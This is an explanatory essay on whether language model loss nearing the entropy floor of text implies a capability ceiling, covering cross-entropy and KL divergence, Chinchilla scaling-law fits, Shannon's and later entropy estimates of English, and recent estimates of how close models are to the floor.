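# Whether language model loss near its entropy floor implies a capability ceiling

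## What language model loss measures, and the argument for a ceiling

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next piece of the writing well. They track its progress with the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts on average. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. This minimum loss is the entropy of the text, also called the entropy floor.

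Some people think language models are running out of room to improve because the gap between the loss of large models and this floor is shrinking. Others reply that the last small reductions in loss reflect much of the knowledge and reasoning that users want, or that newer training methods do not depend on this loss. The dispute involves both uncontested mathematics and several empirical claims that are open to doubt.

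### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and GPT-4 uses a list of about 100,000 of them. Given the preceding text, called the context, a model outputs the probability that each token on its list comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads a little over words such as "a" and "known".

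Pretraining is the long first phase of a language model's training. The model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous collection of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Researchers call the result a base model, which later phases of training turn into a chatbot or assistant.

The loss on one token is the logarithm of one divided by the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

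loss on a token = log (1 / probability given to that token)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero on that token. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, which is what people mean by a language model's loss. Most research papers use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

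Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. It gives the effective number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 2.6 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 13.

Different models cut text into tokens of different lengths, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Researchers often convert them to bits per byte of text (a byte is roughly one character of English). *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) divides the loss in nats per token by the natural logarithm of 2, then by the average number of bytes per token. Its tokens average 3.92 bytes on general web text and 2.82 on mathematical text, so a loss of 2.6 nats per token would be about 0.96 bits per byte on the web text and 1.33 on the mathematical text.

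### Entropy and reducible loss

Suppose that the same context came up a huge number of times in human writing, and that someone recorded how often each token followed it. Those frequencies are the true probabilities, p. This is an idealisation, since most long contexts occur only once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), p is the distribution from which humans generate the next word. Let q stand for the probabilities that the model gives. Three quantities follow, each a sum over all possible next tokens:

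- entropy: Σ p log (1/p)
- expected cross-entropy loss: Σ p log (1/q)
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p log (p/q)

The entropy is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities exactly. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. To connect the three, write 1/q as (1/p) × (p/q) and take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. Weighting by p and adding up over the tokens gives

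loss = entropy + KL divergence

The KL divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number y is at most y − 1. Substituting q/p for y shows that the sum of p ln (q/p), which is the negative of the KL divergence, is at most the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, and that difference is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q equals p for every token. So no model can have an expected loss below the entropy, and only a model that matches the true probabilities exactly can reach it.

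For example, if three tokens are possible, with true probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.661 + 0.434 + 0.434, or about 1.53 bits. About 0.03 bits of that is KL divergence, which better prediction could remove. The remaining 1.5 bits are the entropy, which no change to the model can reduce.

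| Model's probabilities | Loss (bits) | Loss above entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.500 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.529 | 0.029 | 2.89 |
| one third each | 1.585 | 0.085 | 3.00 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.822 | 0.322 | 3.54 |

The model in the bottom row assigns the highest probability to the same token as the perfect model in the top row, so their single best guesses are the same and are right half the time. The bottom model has a much higher loss because it is overconfident. The top row also illustrates the point from *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) that even an omniscient predictor has a loss above zero, because knowing a coin's odds doesn't reveal how it will land.

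In real text, entropy varies by position. It is close to zero after "The capital of France is the city of" and much higher at the start of a new paragraph. The entropy floor is the average over all positions. The reducible loss is the loss minus this floor, which equals the average KL divergence. The terms "reducible" and "irreducible" loss come from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of image, video, text and mathematics models.

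Developers can measure the loss directly, but not the entropy and error that add up to it. A loss of 1.53 bits might consist of 1.5 bits of entropy and 0.03 of error, or of 0.5 bits of entropy and 1.03 of error. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* also warns that separating the two requires an estimate of the entropy obtained from people, since people wrote the text.

### The scaling law

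Researchers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a formula that they fit to the losses of many training runs in order to predict the loss of a larger one. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and which takes its name from one of their models:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and A, B, α, β and E are constants that researchers fit to the data. The term with N is the loss that comes from a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term with D is the loss that comes from training on too little text, and it shrinks as the amount of text grows. The constant E is the loss that this family of models would approach with unlimited size and data.

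The size and data terms of the loss fall slowly. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives the Chinchilla exponents as about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, so halving the size term takes a model nearly 8 times larger, and halving the data term takes about 12 times more text. Training compute grows roughly with the product of model size and data. For training runs that split a fixed compute budget optimally between the two, Liu's simplified law has the reducible part of the loss falling in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so each halving takes 64 times more compute.

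On ordinary axes, such a curve drops steeply and then flattens towards E. Researchers usually plot it on logarithmic axes, where it can look like a steady descent with no diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that this appearance is deceptive. Flattening alone does not mean the law has failed. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on Gwern Branwen's website, reserves the phrase "diminishing returns" for models that do worse than the known power law predicts.

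E is a constant fitted by extrapolating the loss curve, and it may not equal the entropy of text. Liu describes it as containing at least the entropy. The undated blog post *On AI Scaling* gives an example of what else it may contain. If a dataset has an entropy of 2 bits per token, but the best possible setting of the model's parameters still has a loss of 2.1, the curve levels off at 2.1. Henighan and colleagues proposed reading the fitted constant as an estimate of the entropy, on the condition that an infinitely large model of the same type, with unlimited data, would match the true distribution exactly.

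### The argument for a ceiling

The argument that these facts imply a limit on capability has four premises:

1. Text has a fixed entropy floor, and no predictor's average loss can go below it.
2. Current models are already near that floor.
3. When little loss remains to remove, little capability remains to gain.
4. Language models become more capable by lowering this loss, and in no other way.

If all four premises are true, language models are close to the limit of their capabilities. The argument fails if any premise is false. For example, if the floor is far below the loss of current models, they have a lot of room to improve. Even a model whose loss is at the floor could become more capable through some other kind of training.

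This four-part version of the argument is a reconstruction. The writers who came closest to making it between 2024 and 2026 each defend some of its premises, and several reject others outright.

The nearest match is the blog post *On AI Scaling*. The blogger takes the constant in the Chinchilla law to be the entropy of internet text (misreading a figure in nats as bits), notes that it makes up most of the loss once models are large enough, and concludes that "the model can only be as good as the data it's provided with". For example, a model that learns chess from the games of players rated 2000 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, will approach a rating of 2000, and adding games by players rated 1000 will make it worse. The blogger also expects learning to slow near the floor, because each new token then contains little that the model has not already learned. But the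 blogger makes an exception for tasks where a computer can check success, such as chess, code and proofs. A model can generate its own training data for these tasks by trial, and "there's no limit to what you can do with this method". The blogger therefore rejects premise 4, at least for a large and useful class of tasks.

The chess example also conflates a limit from entropy with a limit from imitation. Entropy measures how unpredictable the moves are, whereas the rating measures how good they are. Perfectly predictable games between weak players would have zero entropy, but a model trained to imitate them would still play weakly. The example therefore supports a limit from imitation, which holds whether the entropy is high or low.

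Badger and Neligeorge, who work at IBM, defend the existence of a floor, writing that "there exists a limit to how accurate any language model can become". They mean accuracy at predicting text, and they leave open what happens to other abilities near that limit. *The 75% Ghost*, a blog post on Claude Shannon's early estimates of the entropy of English, calls the entropy "the hard mathematical floor", but adds that a training run whose loss has stopped falling has usually reached the capacity of its architecture, not the floor.

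Majumdar (2026) makes the most formal claim of a ceiling in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*: "Every generative task has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed". He defines the ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes. If the right output carries 4 bits of uncertainty without the prompt, and the prompt removes 3 of them, the ceiling is 0.75. A model sees only the prompt, and processing the prompt cannot add information about the right output, so no amount of scaling lets a model exceed the ceiling.

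Majumdar's ceiling, however, applies to a particular task, not to text in general. It equals 1, meaning perfect performance is possible, for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, and it rises for many other tasks when the user supplies more context. His treatment of code bears directly on premise 3 because it shows that the entropy of the tokens and the limit on the task are separate quantities. Many different programs pass the same tests, so the entropy of a program's next token stays above zero even though a perfect solution exists.

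Other predictions of a plateau rest on different grounds. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the scaling laws are so slow that bringing the reliability of language models up to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure". In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggested in their newsletter AI Snake Oil that models may learn only the tasks represented in their training data, and that more data will stop helping once all those tasks are represented. "Every traditional machine learning model eventually plateaus; maybe LLMs are no different," they wrote. But they call perplexity "more or less irrelevant to end users", so they would not infer a limit on capability from a loss near its floor. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* summarised press reports in which people inside the large AI companies described diminishing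 returns from bigger models. Those reports concerned the pace of improvement and did not argue from entropy.

Henighan and colleagues disputed Premise 3 in 2020, before the current debate. They wrote that returns may not diminish as the loss approaches its irreducible value, because the remaining KL divergence may still contain important information about meaning. As evidence, they took image-generation models, trained them further to classify images, and found that classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had nearly levelled off. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) calls pretraining loss "an imperfect proxy" for the abilities that developers care about, because a lower loss does not reliably mean better performance on tasks.

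Support for premise 4 comes mostly from doubts about reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs and rewards good ones. Patel (2023) wrote *Will scaling work?* as a debate between two invented characters. The Skeptic objects that "no one has demonstrated a method to actually increase the model's underlying abilities" with reinforcement learning, and concedes only that it brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Liu remarks in passing that reinforcement learning "can only strengthen existing behaviors". Patel wrote in December 2023, before most of the evidence on this question existed.

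### The strongest version

A careful argument for the ceiling starts with how training works. A model produces a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. On average, pretraining pushes each score up or down in proportion to the true probability minus the model's probability. In the three-token example, the model that gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gets a push of +0.1 on the first score and −0.05 on each of the others. For the model that matches the true probabilities, every average push is zero, so it can't learn anything from its remaining loss of 1.5 bits. As the reducible loss shrinks, so does the part of the training signal that carries information, and by Liu's law each further halving of the reducible loss takes 64 times more compute.

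The defender would then argue that a model at the floor has the knowledge and the mistakes of the people who wrote its training text, in the proportions in which they wrote them down, and that more pretraining on the same kind of text would add nothing. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a blog post on the origin of scaling laws, similarly calls a model limited only by its data "essentially a compressed mirror of the dataset".

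On this view, reinforcement learning does not necessarily raise the ceiling, because a reward can only reinforce an answer that the model sometimes produces. Patel's other character, the Believer, sees the same point as grounds for optimism. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that success and make it more frequent. A defender of the ceiling would answer that the base model has to produce the first success, so the limit on pretraining also applies to any later training.

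This version of the argument requires that the reducible loss left in current models is small in a sense that matters for what they can do, and that reinforcement learning cannot build far beyond its starting point. It does not require loss to be a perfect measure of ability, and it leaves open how high the ceiling is. Patel, writing in his own voice, expects that a model that reached the irreducible loss would be "smart enough to automate most cognitive labor", but he doubts that anyone will get near that loss without new sources of training data.

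## Whether text has a single, fixed entropy

Premise 1 of the ceiling argument is that text has a fixed entropy floor. The proof that no model's expected loss can go below the entropy assumes one set of true probabilities. It does not show that text has only one such set, and therefore one entropy. Researchers have estimated the entropy of English since 1951, and their estimates vary with the kind of text, how much preceding text the predictor sees, and what else the predictor knows.

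### Estimates from people

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated how uncertain the next letter of a text is to someone who knows the letters before it. Shannon used an alphabet of 27 symbols (26 letters and the space). If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Knowing how often each letter occurs lowers this to 4.03 bits, knowing the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.32, and knowing those of triples lowers it to about 3.1. Frequency tables for longer sequences did not exist, so Shannon relied on people's implicit knowledge of which letters tend to follow others.

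In Shannon's guessing game, a subject sees the start of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next letter until she gets it right, then moves on to the one after. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

This list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the list alone. Shannon could therefore work with the entropy of the guess counts, which is easier to handle because most of the counts are 1. He used 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With about 100 letters of preceding text, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and Shannon calculated that the entropy lay between 0.6 and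 1.3 bits per letter.

Guess counts give a range for a text's entropy, not a single figure. Suppose the first guess is right three quarters of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. Every letter might have one candidate with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits per letter. Or half of the letters might be certain and the other half equally likely to be either of two candidates, which gives 0.5 bits. These two figures are exactly the upper and lower bounds that Shannon's formulas give for these guess counts. As the text-compression researcher Matt Mahoney explains, many different sets of probabilities produce the same ranking of guesses. Shannon also proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, who always guesses in the best possible order, and relied on rough calculations to argue that it holds for a human one.

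Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. The subject starts with a capital of 1 and spreads it over the 27 symbols. The bet on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1, and the subject loses the rest. Someone who puts a share b of the capital on the correct symbol therefore multiplies the capital by 27b. If the capital after n symbols is S, then

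log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S = average of log₂ (1/b)

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss with a person in place of the model, so over a long text it gives an upper bound on the entropy. The experiment cannot show how much of the total is the bettor's own error. Mahoney notes that people tend to bet too much on unlikely outcomes, which raises the estimate. Pooling the subjects' bets lowered the estimate for the Jefferson biography to 1.25 bits, which Teahan and Cleary (1996) quote in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* as the upper bound from the experiment.

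Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated Shannon's game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They estimated an entropy rate of around 1.4 bits per character from all the trials and about 1.22 from a selection of the better ones. They concluded that a stable estimate may take as many as 1,000 predictions at each context length, and that smaller samples may underestimate the entropy rate. Shannon had 100 predictions at each length, all from one person.

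| Experiment | Subjects | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, guessing | 1 | Jefferson biography, about 100 letters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King, betting | 12 | Jefferson biography, up to 75 characters | 1.29 to 1.90 |
| Cover and King, betting | 2 | Popular psychology book, 220 characters | 1.26 and 1.30 |
| Ren and colleagues, guessing | 683 | Newspaper sentences | about 1.22 |

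These figures appear to agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Ren and colleagues also report a small repeat of Shannon's game in which eight people guessed text from four books, and the upper bounds ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits.

### Longer contexts

The journal editorial *Information Theory and Language* reports that by 2020 the best neural language models predicted English at just above 1 bit per character, better than the human subjects. Such models can also play Shannon's game with far more preceding text than a person would put up with. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) used four language models to measure predictability with up to about 10,000 characters of context, a hundred times as much as in Shannon's longest test.

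Three of the models are publicly available: OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, and Qwen3 8B from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. Scheibner and colleagues trained the fourth model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on at least a hundred times less text than the others. It can read at most 2,048 tokens at once.

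The researchers tested the models on C4 (a filtered collection of web pages), English Wikipedia, Simple English Wikipedia, BBC news articles, stories, summaries and analyses of those stories, and two poetry collections. The BBC articles carry dates, so researchers can choose ones that the models cannot have seen in training.

At each position, they calculated the code length, which is the number of bits an encoder using the model's probabilities would need to store the next token. This is the same as the model's loss on that token. The average code length at a given context length is an upper bound on the entropy at that context length. They converted the results to bits per character to compare the four models.

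On web text, the average code length was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters and kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters. No model showed a plateau, and three of the four agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Code lengths on Wikipedia also kept falling. Poetry was much harder to predict, and its code length seemed to approach a real plateau, although the poetry samples were 2,048 tokens long, half as long as the web and Wikipedia samples.

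Average uncertainty per token falls as context grows, partly because more tokens become almost certain. Scheibner and colleagues measured OLMo 2 1B's uncertainty about each next token of web text. As the context grew, a cluster of tokens with nearly zero uncertainty appeared and kept growing, while the uncertainty of the other tokens slowly declined. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in the average. Spelling and grammar did not produce such a cluster at short contexts. One likely cause is repetition, since long documents often reuse names and phrases.

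These results are good evidence, but not proof, that the floor depends on context length. The code length is only an upper bound on the entropy, so the true entropy could level off at a shorter context while the models kept getting closer to it. The web samples started near the beginning of each document, so a longer context always meant a later position on the page. If web pages become more repetitive towards the end, that explains some of the fall in code length. This explanation is weaker for Wikipedia, because the team cut long articles into several samples.

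Without using a language model, Scheibner and colleagues counted how often pairs of characters occurred at a given distance from each other, and found that one character still carried a little information about another thousands of characters away. They point out that distant characters need not affect each other directly, since a document's topic, for example, influences the words at both ends. On that account, a longer context helps by identifying the topic more precisely, and the uncertainty left once the topic is known must be less than half a bit per character.

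In three of the models, the average uncertainty of the model's predictions matched its code length at long contexts. A model that had found the true probabilities would show this match, but so would much worse predictors, so the match does not show that a model has reached the floor. For example, someone who knows only the frequencies of single letters expects a loss of 4.03 bits and gets 4.03 bits, about three bits above Shannon's estimates.

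### Hilberg's conjecture

The entropy of the next character might keep falling towards zero as the context grows. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed this in 1990 after replotting Shannon's results on logarithmic axes. Shannon had taken the results to show that entropy levels off at around 100 letters of context. Hilberg argued that they fit a decline in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length.

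Suppose the next character carries 1 bit of information after 100 characters of context. Under Hilberg's law, it would carry 0.1 bits after 10,000 characters and 0.01 bits after a million. The total information in a text would still grow, but only with the square root of its length, so the average per character would tend to zero. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) notes that, with an unlimited past, the next character would then almost surely be a function of what came before. The entropy floor for unlimited context would be zero, and all of a model's loss in that limit would be error.

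The evidence for this strong version is thin. In *Multiperiodic Processes*, Dębowski (2023) points out that Hilberg had only Shannon's estimates for up to 100 letters. A fit to the losses of large language models later gave some support, but Dębowski warns that fitting a power law plus a constant can be numerically unstable. The length of the longest repeated passages in texts also seemed to support it, but turned out to bear on a different kind of entropy. Scheibner and colleagues found that code length falls at long contexts, as Hilberg's law requires, but much more slowly than results at short contexts would suggest.

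Most researchers suppose that the limit is above zero. This is compatible with a weaker form of Hilberg's law, in which the total entropy of a text is a constant amount per character plus a part that grows as a power of its length. Dębowski describes an imaginary language that behaves this way. Each token names a numbered fact and gives its value, 0 or 1, such as "fact 7 is 1". The values never change, and low-numbered facts come up more often than high-numbered ones. A reader with no prior knowledge needs one bit to learn a fact's value the first time it appears and none when it appears again. The choice of which fact to mention next stays random, so the entropy per token never reaches zero. But the share of tokens that reveal a new value keeps shrinking, so the text becomes more predictable as it goes on.

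Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated how fast entropy falls as context grows by training small models and measuring their loss at each context length. They describe the gap between the entropy at a context of n tokens and its limit as proportional to 1/n^γ, where γ = 0.5 gives Hilberg's original law. They obtained γ = 0.325 for simple children's stories written by language models and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Halving the gap therefore takes about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times as much for the articles, compared with 4 times under Hilberg's law. However, they fitted only the early part of the decline, and their formula works whether or not the limit is zero.

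Their theory also connects context length to the scaling law. More training text lets a model detect weaker correlations between more distant tokens, so it can use a longer context, and its loss falls towards the lower entropy at that length. Scheibner and colleagues saw a similar pattern while training their own model. Its loss at short contexts quickly approached its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly.

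Other measurements are consistent with a constant rate. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured the total loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 925 short stories from Reddit. They fitted a straight line to total loss against story length and got a slope of 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character. But the stories were only about 100 to 2,500 tokens long, and the fit would hardly reveal a slow decline in the rate. Neither these stories nor the longer web texts show the entropy rate's eventual value.

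### The corpus and the information in the context

The floor also depends on which texts are measured. Zhong and colleagues found the lowest entropy in children's stories, higher values in fiction and the highest in modern poetry. Shannon had already observed that people predicted newspapers, scientific work and poetry somewhat less accurately than ordinary literary prose. Scheibner and colleagues caution that such differences may partly reflect how much of each genre was in the models' training data.

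The entropy of a text collection depends on the mix of text in it. A long string of random digits has an entropy of 3.32 bits per character, and a file that repeats one sentence forever has an entropy close to zero. A collection made up of equal parts of each has an entropy of about 1.66 bits per character, and changing the proportions can move that figure anywhere between 0 and 3.32. Developers also change the entropy of a training set, on a smaller scale, when they filter web pages or add more computer code. A lower loss after such a change may mean only that the new text is easier to predict.

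There is no special reason to treat any particular mixture as the right one. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) raises the question of whether the probabilities should describe one register of one language or every register of every language. *Excess entropy in natural language* concludes that it seems impossible to identify a correct probability distribution for natural language.

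Adding information to the context also lowers the entropy floor for the same text. Suppose an email begins "The conference will take place in" and, from the email alone, eight cities are equally likely. The entropy of the next word is 3 bits. If a search tool adds the organisers' shortlist of two cities to the context, the entropy falls to 1 bit. If it adds the final announcement, the entropy falls to zero.

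In general, if C is the original context and D is the added document, then

entropy given C − entropy given C and D = information that D adds about the next token

The difference is never negative on average, for the same reason that no model's expected loss can be below the entropy. A predictor that ignores D uses the probabilities that are right for C alone, and its extra expected loss is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. If D has nothing to do with the next token, the difference is zero.

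Background knowledge has a similar effect. In Dębowski's imaginary language, a reader who has already learned the facts from other texts does not need the extra bit at a fact's first mention. The entropy of a document is therefore lower for someone who already knows its subject. Pretraining gives a model much of this background before it reads the first word. Scheibner and colleagues similarly distinguish their models from compression programs that learn only from the text they compress. They consider entropy given prior knowledge closer to what people usually mean by the entropy of English.

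### Missing information and missing computation

A token can be hard to predict because the context lacks information, or because working out the answer takes more computation than the predictor can do. Entropy measures only the difficulty that comes from missing information.

In a text that correctly lists the digits of pi, the definition of pi determines every digit, so the entropy of the next digit is zero. But a predictor that has not memorised the billionth digit and has no time to calculate it can do no better than give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, and its loss is 3.32 bits. Likewise, the equation 3x + 7 = 52 determines that x is 15, but a reader who cannot do algebra will still be unsure what comes after "x =". Much harder equations leave much better readers unsure in the same way.

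The loss on these tokens is entirely KL divergence, so it counts as reducible. But more training may not remove it if the model can do only a limited amount of calculation per token. By contrast, no amount of calculation helps predict a coin toss whose outcome does not depend on anything in the context.

*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines entropy relative to a chosen family of predictors, V, such as all models of a certain size. The V-entropy of an outcome is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can achieve. The predictive V-information in a context is how much seeing the context lowers the V-entropy. If V contains every possible predictor, these quantities equal ordinary entropy and information.

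Given the definition of pi, the V-entropy of its billionth digit is 3.32 bits for a family of predictors that cannot calculate the digit and zero for a family that can run a program to compute it. The definition therefore provides no usable information to the first family and 3.32 bits to the second.

Processing a prompt cannot add ordinary information about the answer, as Majumdar's argument requires, but it can add usable information. Suppose a model can add, and can multiply by a single digit or a multiple of ten, but cannot multiply 17 by 24 in one step. If it first writes down that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add the two results to get 408. The ordinary entropy of the answer is zero before and after it writes those lines, but the V-entropy falls because the model can do the remaining calculation.

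A retrieved document can supply information that the prompt lacks, and writing out intermediate steps can make information already in the prompt usable. A model that predicts the answer immediately may have a high loss on problems it could solve by working through the steps, so its loss on the answer token is a poor guide to what it can do with more time.

### The floor that the ceiling argument needs

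Premise 1 is true only for a particular collection of text, with a particular context length and particular information available to the predictor. Together these determine the entropy floor, but "text" or "English" in general has no single entropy.

The kind of text, the symbol set and the length of context all matter when comparing a model's loss with a published entropy estimate. Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character is for literary prose in 27 symbols, with 100 letters of context. A modern model tested on web pages must also predict capitals, punctuation and digits, and it can use thousands of characters of context. A loss of 0.7 bits per character on web pages therefore does not put the model 0.1 bits from Shannon's lower bound, or meaningfully below his upper bound.

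The floor for pretraining loss is the entropy of the developer's training text, averaged over all positions, at the context length used in training. Anyone who claims that models are near this floor has to estimate it first. Even a correct estimate would not apply to a system that reads retrieved documents or a longer context, since the entropy is lower there. It would also not limit what a model can work out when the context already determines the answer, because the answer's tokens add nothing to the floor. If the developer changes the mix of training text, the floor changes too, and the distance to it has to be estimated again.

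## How close current models are to the floor

Premise 2 of the ceiling argument is that current models are near the entropy floor. Researchers cannot measure the floor directly, so they usually estimate it with the constant E in a fitted scaling law.

### How researchers obtain a fitted floor

Researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record each model's final loss. For the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Researchers then choose a formula and fit its constants to the recorded losses. The Chinchilla formula has five constants: A, B, α, β and E.

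A program starts from a guess at all five constants, compares the formula's predictions with the recorded losses, and adjusts the constants until no small change improves the match. A bad starting guess can lead to a poor solution, so the program repeats this process from many starting guesses (4,500 in the usual Chinchilla recipe) and keeps the best result.

E is an extrapolation to unlimited model size and training text, and no run in the data comes near that point. The loss axis in the published chart of the Chinchilla runs starts at 2.00 nats per token, and every floor that researchers have fitted to those runs is well below that value.

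### Two floors from the same runs

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated the floor at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colours of the dots in the original paper's chart, to an accuracy of about 0.01. The same formula then gave a floor of 1.82. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so their program stopped before it found the best constants. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

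A model with a loss of 2.0 has 0.31 nats of reducible loss (15% of its loss) under the original floor and 0.18 nats (9%) under the refitted floor. Correcting the fitting procedure reduced the estimated room for improvement by about two fifths.

Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate of the floor. They computed it by refitting the same formula to random resamples of the same runs, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong far outside the range of the data.

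### What the fitted floor depends on

Over a limited range of compute, a high floor that the loss approaches quickly looks much like a low floor that it approaches slowly. For example, suppose one hypothetical law has a floor of 1.6 nats and a reducible loss that starts at 0.6 and falls as compute to the power −1/6. Another has no floor, and its loss falls from 2.2 as compute to the power −0.0395. Both give 2.20 at the start and 2.01 after ten times the compute, and they differ by less than 0.01 in between. After a million times the compute, the law with a floor gives 1.66 and the law without one gives 1.27.

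*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, fitted each system using only six points over about a tenfold range of compute. The fitted floor traded off strongly with the fitted slope, and lowering the floor lowered every exponent.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much fits to such data can vary. They took four published series of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the runs behind Meta's Llama 3. For each series they fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, searched for other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the series. Depending on the series, the most pessimistic fit predicted that reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic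 one did. Part of that spread comes from the usual search procedure, which missed the best possible match by 2% to 180%. But on an artificial data set, two fits that were both within 1% of the best match still differed by a factor of about 75, so a better search would not remove all of the spread.

The choice of formula matters even more, since it can determine in advance whether there is a floor. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2020 has no constant term, so its predicted loss tends to zero. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while a rival formula called Farseer allowed a limit at or near zero. The paper argues for Farseer on the grounds that a long enough stretch of text occurs only once in any finite collection, so the token after it is certain. That reasoning holds for a model that has memorised the collection, but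 it does not show that new text has zero entropy, because the model has not seen what follows a new stretch of text.

A loss formula with a constant term also makes the floor look dominant eventually, whatever the constant's value. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists among its own limitations that, at large enough compute budgets, E makes up practically the whole loss and every way of dividing compute between model size and data comes out equally good. This result follows from the formula and is not a separate observation about models.

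The range of model sizes can also change the fitted law. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial losses for only the small models that Kaplan and colleagues had used. Like them, it left the parameters that store the vocabulary out of its parameter counts. A fit to these losses gave roughly Kaplan's rule, rather than Chinchilla's, for how model size should grow with compute.

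The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats per token is specific to one tokenizer. It equals 0.61 bits per byte if tokens average 4 bytes and 0.81 if they average 3.

### Estimates for recent open models

The most useful recent estimates of the floor come from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which studies ensembles, or groups of models whose predictions are combined. Combining predictions cancels the errors that the models do not share and leaves the errors they share. An estimate of the floor was needed to calculate what share of the total error an ensemble can remove.

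Part of their work used small models that read text one byte at a time and see at most 512 bytes of context, or roughly a paragraph. For this part they adopted a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models under the same context limit. Their appendix describes the extrapolation in one sentence, without giving a formula or listing the models used. The lowest loss of any released model under these conditions was 0.638, by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682. If the floor is 0.593, about 7% of Kimi's loss and 13% of DeepSeek's is reducible.

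Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also repeated their calculations with the floor set at Kimi's own loss, the highest value it could have. Kimi would then have nothing left to gain on this test, and DeepSeek would have 6.5%. Their data cannot rule out either value for the floor.

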